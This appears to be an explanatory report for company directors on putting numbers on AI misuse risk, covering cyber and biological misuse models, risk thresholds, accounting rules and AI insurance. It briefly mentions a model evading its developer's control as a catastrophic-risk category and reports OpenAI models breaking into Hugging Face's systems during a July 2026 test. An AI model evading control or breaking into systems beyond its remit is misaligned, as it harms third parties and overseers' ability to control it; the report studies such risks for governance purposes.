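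Three independent estimates are unlikely to all be badly wrong in the same direction, and modellers use Monte Carlo simulation to account for this. A computer picks a value for each stage from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process thousands of times. If each factor-of-two range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and as likely to halve a value as to double it, 90% of the results fall between about $190 million and $2.1 billion. The average is about $810 million, which is higher than $624 million because doubling a loss adds more dollars than halving it removes. About a quarter of the results exceed $1 billion, which a director may find more useful to know than the average.

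The errors may also have a common cause. If the experts misjudged how capable the AI is, they probably got all three figures wrong in the same direction. If the errors are perfectly linked, the 90% range is again $78 million to $5 billion. Whether the modellers treat the errors as independent or linked therefore matters as much as any single estimate, and a board that receives only the final range should ask which they assumed.

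Some errors cancel out when modellers compare estimated losses with and without AI. If they missed half the criminal groups, they probably missed them in both cases, so the ratio between the two losses can be fairly accurate even if both dollar figures are wrong.

A developer also needs to know how much of the extra $424 million its own models cause. If safeguards stopped three quarters of the attackers from getting help from AI, the total would fall to $306 million, still $106 million more than without AI. The developer's marginal risk could be even smaller, because attackers who can't use its model may use someone else's.

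### What nuclear engineers learned

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. For each fault, such as a broken pipe, his team drew an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. To estimate how often a safety system would fail, they drew a fault tree, working backwards from the failure to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Using this approach, which became known as probabilistic risk assessment, they estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

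In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread the situation. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, so the accident strengthened the case for the method but did not confirm the exact figure.

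By 2011, accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores in roughly 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. The comparison with Rasmussen's figure is rough, because he studied only American designs, but it suggests that real reactors were more dangerous than he estimated. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled backup generators at several reactors. A modeller who had assumed that those generators would fail independently would have badly underestimated the risk.

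Reactors at least have a fixed design and parts that engineers can test separately. General-purpose AI models don't have a comparable list of parts, and people keep finding new uses for them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes that assessors search for hazards by examining different aspects of a system, instead of relying on a list of known failures. Using a workbook, they then trace chains of cause and effect forwards from a hazard and backwards from a harm, and record how uncertain they are and why. This could help a company notice a way that a disaster could happen that nobody had considered, but the assessors would still need a source for the probabilities.

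Many of those probabilities have to come from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. But the commission's experts can draw on decades of operating experience, while some AI risks have no precedent.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

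The most detailed public attempt to apply this method to AI misuse comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. They chose realistic combinations of attacker, target and method that they expected AI to affect, favouring those that had been common in the past. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the general method.

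Each of the nine models multiplies together the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The team broke down the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. An attack succeeds only if every tactic it needs succeeds, so small improvements in each tactic compound. If an attack needs five tactics that each work 80% of the time, it succeeds about 33% of the time. If AI raises each tactic's success rate to 90%, the attack succeeds about 59% of the time.

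The team based its estimate of risk without AI on historical records and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. It linked the risk to two public tests of AI models. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The team asked experts to assume that an AI model could complete a particular task and everything easier, and then estimate how much it would help an attacker at each stage. Anyone can use those answers to update the risk estimate from a new model's test results without consulting the experts again.

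The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and submitted revised estimates separately. A model of this size needs about 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the process can take months.

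For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of people. It answered the questions as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

Each run of the simulation took all its values from the same expert. If an expert was pessimistic about both the number of attackers and their chance of success, those estimates were therefore used together. This is a sensible way to handle linked errors, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

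### What SaferAI found

AI at the level of autumn 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the biggest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses were larger still for a future AI that could complete every task in both tests. Depending on the scenario, AI increased the number of attackers, made each attack more likely to succeed, or made each attack more damaging. A company that only tested whether its model improved hackers' success rate would therefore miss part of the risk.

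The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues traced part of the fall to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so the fall is not good evidence that AI protects large companies from ransomware.

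The team could compare human experts with experts simulated by Claude only on the small-business scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded in the model, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times larger than Claude's. If the same gap exists in the other scenarios, their published results could be far too low.

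The human experts also had difficulties. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, which suggests that some were overconfident. The headline figure, the average of the human results, lay above the middle half of the distribution. It therefore depended heavily on a few extreme outcomes, which people find especially hard to estimate.

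Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers could use an AI model's full abilities despite any safeguards, and that defenders would not improve their protection. Both assumptions probably make the estimates too high. But they also counted only economic harm and did not model the most extreme losses separately, which probably makes the estimates too low. The paper doesn't show which errors are larger.

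The method is especially hard to apply to new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Modellers would instead need to choose an absolute number of future attacks, with no past attacks to base it on.

The 2025 estimates also quickly became outdated. The most capable AI in the study could solve 55% of the Cybench puzzles and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The study's upper setting, in which AI completes all the tasks, is probably a better guide to late 2026 than its "state of the art" setting.

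The models are still useful for deciding what to do first. AI tended to help attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage, so a developer could concentrate its safeguards there. Because the estimates are published, critics can also change the ones they disagree with. For example, a specialist who thinks ransomware groups can't recruit as fast as the experts assumed can change that figure and see how much the estimated risk falls.

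### Estimating biological misuse

A model of biological misuse would have similar stages. Modellers would estimate how many people want to cause an outbreak, how many could make a dangerous agent, how many could release it effectively and how many people it would kill. Researchers have measured parts of this path more often than they have modelled all of it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much AI models helped novices with computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments and worked for up to 13 hours, some with access to several models. Those with access did substantially better. Earlier tests had mostly given a model a single question and marked its answer, so this study was closer to how a determined person would use AI.

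A modeller could use that result to estimate how many more people now have the necessary knowledge. It doesn't show how many of them would want to grow a virus, or whether they could do it in a laboratory, where hands-on skill matters and materials can be hard to get. If the number of people with the knowledge tripled but almost none of them could do the laboratory work, the risk might rise very little.

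In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group that studies prediction, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the whole path at once. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4% if developers added strong safeguards and suppliers screened orders for synthetic DNA. An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year:

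0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200

These figures give a board the information it needs, which is a probability, a severity and the effect of safeguards. But they are only opinions that nobody can check against a record of such epidemics. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched them.

### The experts' forecasting record

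The virologists' test was part of a broader pattern of underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer, but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

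Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but models reached 94% by September of that year. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would first solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

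Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, including his own, so his article is not a systematic sample. It does include predictions that he thinks were right. He and most other forecasters had expected little effect on economic output or employment by late 2026.

People who forecast harm have to predict both what AI will be able to do and what will happen in the world as a result. Experts have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, but rapid progress on tests did not quickly transform the economy. An expert who raised every estimate of harm to correct for past errors might therefore overcorrect. Todd's scores mostly concern abilities and revenue, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone can predict attacks or deaths.

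SaferAI's design avoids part of this problem. SaferAI asked its experts to estimate what attackers could do once AI had completed a given task, so they did not have to predict when that would happen. Their estimates can therefore hold even if AI completes the task earlier or later than expected, although they could still be wrong about the effect on attackers. To check that effect, researchers would have to compare the predicted increases with later crime figures, which are incomplete because many victims don't report attacks.

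Experts disagree much more about the most extreme outcomes. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The groups spent months exchanging arguments but hardly changed their estimates. The institute later scored the short-term questions and found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. Track records would therefore give a board little help in choosing which estimate to rely on, because forecasters with good records also disagree.

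Testing the experts can improve some of these estimates. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in expert judgement, developed a method of asking experts questions with known answers, then giving more weight to those who answer well and know how uncertain they are. Developers could write such questions about recent cyberattacks. For extinction or the first large biological attack, they would have to assume that experts who do well on ordinary questions also estimate these risks well.

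### What a risk threshold would do

A risk estimate is most useful to a board that has decided in advance what it will do if the estimate reaches a particular level. Regulators of older industries set such levels by combining a specified harm with a probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Aircraft makers have to show that a catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, which usually means less than one in a billion flight hours.

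Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds. The companies instead judged whether a model was too dangerous to release by its capabilities. The paper describes two ways to use a risk threshold. A company could estimate the risk from a model and refuse to release the model if the estimate exceeded the threshold. Or it could use the threshold to decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and then make its day-to-day decisions by testing for those capabilities.

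Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect use for now, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models will contribute to a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If it expects five groups a year to try, each can have at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. The company's biologists then work out which model skills would raise a group's chance above that level, and its testers check each new model for those skills.

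Directors are well placed to help with the first step, setting a risk threshold, because choosing how many deaths to risk, and at what probability, doesn't require knowledge of machine learning. They can also do this before a profitable model is waiting for release. Without a threshold, specialists may still choose a reasonable capability level, but nobody else can see how much danger they thought was acceptable.

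The estimates that connect the two thresholds remain uncertain. If a company assumes that five groups will try to build a weapon and 50 do, it is accepting ten times the risk it intended, and its capability tests won't reveal the mistake. It would have to revisit the estimate regularly, especially after an attack or a change in who can use its models. Koessler and his co-authors expect risk thresholds to guide decisions more directly if the estimates improve, and they think regulators should ultimately set them. Companies have an interest in choosing a high limit for harm that falls mostly on others.

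### Thresholds with half the number

Lawmakers and developers have so far put numbers on severity much more readily than on probability. For example, California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The law gives no percentage for "foreseeable" or "material".

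The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

Most of the ransomware in the earlier example would fall outside this definition. Criminals direct the attacks, and the $624 million is spread over about 62 incidents of $10 million each. Even if the true total were $5 billion, no single attack would come near $1 billion. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 and still leave a large and fairly measurable harm out of its catastrophic risk assessment.

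SB 53 gives developers some room to publish estimates that turn out to be wrong. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The rule for a prospectus is stricter, because good faith does not protect the company.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company set the bar this high so that the worst dangers would get enough attention. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is now being rewritten. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, it still linked to the 2025 version.

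In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework covers risks that include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. The dollar thresholds in OpenAI's two definitions differ by a factor of more than 100, so a director who hears that a model could cause "severe harm" should ask which document the speaker means.

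Under the newer framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the thresholds that guide its decisions describe what a model can do, and it sets no maximum probability of harm. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has taken the cautious approach of treating the model as having crossed it.

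The EU has gone furthest in asking for probabilities. Developers that follow the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they then compare these estimates with acceptance criteria they defined beforehand. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers. A developer must also allow a safety margin and should go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

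The Code requires developers to consider probability, but lets them choose how to express their estimates. A developer can give a percentage range and a sum in euros, or write "unlikely" and "high" in a matrix. It must define its risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. It also chooses its own risk limit.

SB 53 and OpenAI's two frameworks give a number for severity but not for probability, and the EU Code requires developers to assess both without setting a number for either. A company can't decide when to stop from a severity figure alone, because almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths. A board could itself set the highest yearly probability it would accept for each level of harm. Managers would then have to show that their whole range of estimates fell below that limit, or explain to the directors why they wanted to go ahead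 if part of the range did not.

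## Stating risk in money

A board that has set a maximum acceptable probability of harm still has to decide how much to spend on staying below it. Directors can compare a risk with a safety budget, an insurance premium or the company's cash only if the risk is stated in dollars. AI developers can estimate that figure quite precisely for a computing contract and roughly for a lawsuit. They can also put a dollar figure on the harm from a catastrophe that kills people outside the company, but most of that amount would never appear in the company's accounts.

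### Which risks convert to dollars

Contract risks are the easiest to state in money because contracts specify a price. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX into 2029. *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a summary of Reuters reporting in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, puts the computing commitments in the October prospectus at no less than $518 billion over ten years. About 80% of that, or roughly $414 billion, is under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, so the company would owe that amount even if demand for Claude collapsed.

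Demand is the uncertain part. If a quarter of the SpaceX capacity stood idle, Anthropic would waste about $775 million a month.

Lawsuits and fines are harder to estimate, although the law sometimes caps them. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious violations, and up to 3% for violations of the rules for general-purpose models. For a developer with $68 billion in annual revenue, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, those caps would be about $4.8 billion and $2 billion. The developer's lawyers would still have to estimate how likely a fine was and how large it would be.

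Lost revenue after an incident depends on what customers and governments do next. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers to comply with new US export restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic warned investors of "material revenue losses" from this and other disputes with the government, without giving an amount. If models that bring in half of Anthropic's daily revenue of $185 million went offline for ten days, and customers did not switch to its other models, the company would lose roughly $925 million. That estimate excludes later revenue lost from customers who switch permanently to a competitor, which could exceed the loss from the interruption.

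Catastrophic harm to third parties is the hardest risk to state in money, because a developer can't easily say how likely its models are to cause it or how much of the harm a court would make it pay for. The deaths themselves can be valued. US government agencies put the benefit of preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess new regulations, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would do $1.3 trillion of harm, not counting medical bills or lost output.

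### Expected loss, value at risk and FAIR

Calculating expected loss takes only a probability and an amount, but the result can be the same for a loss that might spoil a quarter's results and one that would destroy almost any company. A 10% chance of losing $100 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion both come to $10 million.

Banks often use value at risk, the loss a company expects not to exceed over a given period, at a chosen level of confidence. A bank might rank its results from the last 500 trading days. If the fifth-worst day lost $40 million, the bank's one-day value at risk at 99% confidence is about $40 million, because it lost more than that on fewer than 1% of days. The calculation needs a long record of gains and losses, or a simulation checked against one. An AI developer could calculate value at risk for the short-term investments where it keeps its cash,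 since those have daily prices.

Value at risk is almost useless for a catastrophe, even if the company somehow knows the odds. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of losing $1 trillion and no other risks. Its one-year value at risk at 99% confidence is zero, because it loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000. A related measure, expected shortfall, averages the losses in the worst 1% of outcomes:

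Expected shortfall = (0.1% ÷ 1%) × $1 trillion = $100 billion

After the 2008 financial crisis, international bank regulators chose expected shortfall to replace value at risk in their rules on trading losses. A director who sees a low value at risk should ask for the expected shortfall too. But someone still has to estimate the 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, and they can't get it from a history without catastrophes.

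In cybersecurity, where companies have fewer records than banks, many risk teams use FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). Jack Jones developed it in the 2000s while he ran information security at the insurer Nationwide. An analyst estimates how often attackers will target something valuable and what share of those attempts will succeed, which together give the number of losses to expect in a year. The analyst then estimates the cost of each loss in two parts. Primary losses follow directly from the event, such as the cost of repairing systems. Secondary losses come from how other people react, such as customers who sue and regulators who impose fines.

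For example, suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to steal a developer's customer records and 1% succeed. Each theft costs $5 million to clean up, and there is a 40% chance that lawsuits and fines will add another $100 million:

Thefts per year = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2

Cost per theft = $5 million + 0.4 × $100 million = $45 million

Expected loss = 0.2 × $45 million = $9 million a year

Analysts enter a range for each figure and run a simulation. They need logs of attempted attacks, tests of the company's defences, and the costs of past incidents at this company or similar ones. A company that has never lost customer records can often get cost figures from insurers or court filings.

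AI is making some of that data out of date. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. A five-year average would probably underestimate the number of attempts.

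Like most corporate risk measures, FAIR includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that their reactions cost the company money. A crime committed with a developer's model would therefore add almost nothing to the secondary loss if nobody traced it to the model.

### When a legal risk enters the accounts

American companies follow a separate accounting standard, ASC 450, when they decide whether to put a possible loss in their financial statements. It covers loss contingencies, which are losses that depend on how an existing situation turns out. A company must record such a loss when it is probable and can be reasonably estimated. If the best estimate is a range and no figure in it is better than the others, the company records the lowest. A developer that expected to lose a lawsuit and pay between $200 million and $2 billion would therefore record $200 million.

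When a loss is only reasonably possible, which means more than remote but less than likely, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts and either estimates the amount or says that it can't. The company usually doesn't have to mention a remote loss.

Anthropic's dispute with authors over pirated books shows how suddenly a dollar figure for a risk can appear. Three authors sued in 2024, accusing the company of downloading their work from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that saving pirated copies in a central library was not. He scheduled a trial for December to decide what Anthropic owed.

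US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, depending mostly on how deliberate the infringement was. For 500,000 works, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion. The Indian Express's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* puts the possible damages in the hundreds of billions. That would require far more than 500,000 works, which was conceivable because Anthropic's library held over seven million pirated copies. At that stage, even an excellent lawyer could have given the directors only a very wide range.

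The two sides settled in August 2025 for about $3,000 per work, or $1.5 billion in total. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that Anthropic paid $300 million in 2025 and had recorded the remaining $1.2 billion as a liability by 30 June 2026. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín did not give final approval, the last court order, until three weeks after that date. The authors were harmed years earlier, when Anthropic copied their books, but it was the settlement that made the payment certain enough to record as a liability.

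The same rule gives investors little information about unsettled disputes, as the open cases show. About 350 authors opted out of the settlement, some of them hoping to recover much more on their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Anthropic also faces claims from music publishers, Canadian news organisations and Reddit, and its prospectus gives no total for the possible cost of all these claims. The music publishers are suing for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, according to Thubron's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. That equals the legal maximum of $150,000 for each of 20,000 songs. At the $3,000 each that the settling authors accepted, the total would be $60 million, so an investor who treats the publishers' demand as a forecast could be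 wrong by a factor of 50.

ASC 450 covers only losses from events that have already happened by the date of the accounts, so a developer can't record a loss for a future catastrophe, such as a cyberattack next year, even if its managers expect one. The rule is sensible, because without it companies could build up vague reserves in good years and use them to make results look better in bad ones. But the lack of a recorded loss doesn't mean that anyone has estimated the risk at zero.

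Claims can also remain unresolved for months. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face then asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for defences for the wider community, and CSIS reported that OpenAI had not agreed. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. Haran Segram, a finance professor at New York University, said that such liability is growing and is not recorded in anyone's accounts.

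### Where limited liability cuts off the figure

Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected losses are:

Society: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

Shareholders: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion at most

The company's measures leave out the other $4 billion, or four fifths of the expected harm. If managers could remove the danger with a safeguard that costs $2 billion, society would gain a net $3 billion, but shareholders would lose at least $1 billion. Managers who looked only at the company's figures would therefore reject the safeguard. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages that a court might award.

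The $5 trillion figure is invented, but disasters of that size do happen. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. It puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion. A large developer could pay for damage on the scale of NotPetya, but it would owe only the part that a court could link to its model.

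Victims would also receive much less than $1 trillion in the example. A developer's market value mostly reflects profits that investors expect it to earn later, and after a disaster they would no longer expect those profits. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September were about an eighth of its value at the offer price, and its suppliers and lenders would also have claims on that money.

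Contracts limit what a developer owes its customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, according to CSIS. A hospital that paid $200,000 a year for a model and then faced $50 million in claims from patients could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The developers make an exception for intellectual property claims and protect customers against them. The caps don't bind people who never signed the contract, but those people still have to prove in court that the developer was at fault.

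Congress could lower AI developers' expected legal costs without reducing the danger by shielding them from liability. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes a continuing dispute over whether to do so. Opponents think the threat of lawsuits makes companies manage risk properly. In the example, a complete shield would reduce the shareholders' expected legal costs from as much as $1 billion to nothing, but society's expected loss would still be at least $5 billion.

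### What insurers will cover

An insurer that sets its price too low loses its own money, so its quote is better evidence of the size of a risk than an estimate from the developer's own staff. A refusal to insure is weaker evidence, because an insurer may understand a risk well but lack the capital to cover it.

Insurers decide whether they can cover a type of risk using a standard list of nine conditions, published in 1982 by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, applied the list to generative AI and found that the technology failed three conditions outright and met only one comfortably. Two of the three failures were that the maximum possible loss has no clear limit and that customers know far more about how they use AI than insurers can find out.

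CSIS adds that AI has no typical loss, citing cases that range from 812 Canadian dollars, over a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid for downloading pirated books. But those two cases have little in common, and an insurer could price them separately.

Many insurers have started to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it could decline to pay if a plaintiff merely mentioned AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording released forms that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, insurers can choose to remove all injury and damage cover, only cover for claims such as defamation, or cover for harm from finished products and services.

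State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, The Information reported in April. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that a review of filings found 2,369 exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by the middle of 2026. But approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusion yet, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. The filings are therefore better evidence of what insurers fear than of what they currently refuse to cover.

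Many older policies still cover AI unintentionally because they don't mention it. In July the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated in a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from this unintended coverage, which nobody had priced. AIUC benefits if customers decide they need a separate policy, but insurers' rush to file exclusions suggests that they are also worried about this exposure.

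A few companies sell policies written for AI:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Largest stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than an agreed standard | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Losses from AI products and agents | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI | Not stated |
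| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for companies with their own models | Not stated |

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that insurers often base these policies on simulations of how frequently a system makes mistakes. An insurer can ask a model the same kind of question 10,000 times, count the errors and set a premium. Insurers can therefore price routine errors, within small limits. Some policies exclude systems that their owners can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models. Ordinary cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, so it doesn't fill the gap.

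Frontier developers need much larger insurance policies than anyone sells. In October 2025, OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the figure was in dispute. Anthropic's settlement with authors was five times the $300 million figure. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

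Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its prospectus, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies have good legal reasons to put such warnings in a prospectus, but brokers and insurers agree with this one.

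### Captives

A company that can't buy enough insurance can set up its own insurer, known as a captive. The parent funds the captive and pays it premiums, and the captive pays the parent's claims. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some internet-era liabilities, and OpenAI has discussed creating one, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting.

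A captive insurer can make a company more disciplined, because someone has to calculate a premium and set money aside before a loss. But it doesn't transfer the risk outside the group. If a developer put $2 billion into a captive and then faced a $5 billion claim, the group would still owe the whole $5 billion. The premium is also poor evidence that anyone can price the risk, since the parent company owns the insurer it is paying. Captives sometimes pass part of their risk to outside reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Directors would learn more from what those reinsurers charge than from the captive's own premium.

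### The nuclear comparison

Cristian Trout, a research fellow at AIUC, argues that insurers could price the catastrophic risks of AI and reduce them. His employer would gain if he is right, although he finished the research before he joined and AIUC did not pay for it. He points out that every new risk lacks a loss record at first, and that insurers can test a running AI model far more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. Insurers already know what some consequences cost, such as an intellectual property lawsuit.

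An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would have a strong reason to prevent it. It could inspect the developer, demand safeguards and charge more if the developer refused. Trout thinks even a crude premium would help, because a company whose premium rose as it deployed more AI would pay for some of the future damage now. An insurer could also correct part of the distortion from limited liability by charging the developer each year for harm that its victims would otherwise bear.

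Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while the government's Reactor Safety Study put it at one in 20,000. He concludes that only the insurers had the right order of magnitude. That comparison depends on what counts as a serious incident, because the government's figure was for core meltdowns, which are rarer. Worldwide, roughly one core has been destroyed or badly damaged per 3,000 reactor-years. Against that record, the insurers' figure was about seven times too high and the government's about seven times too low. Overestimating is the safer mistake for an insurer, and their estimate still shows that people with money at stake can produce a usable figure from very little data.

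Nuclear insurers have never covered the whole risk of an accident. Private companies would not fully insure reactors at a price utilities could afford, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's total liability for an accident. Today each site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all reactor owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. By comparison, the Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion. Nuclear power shows that insurers can price the first part of a catastrophic loss once a government has decided who will bear the rest.

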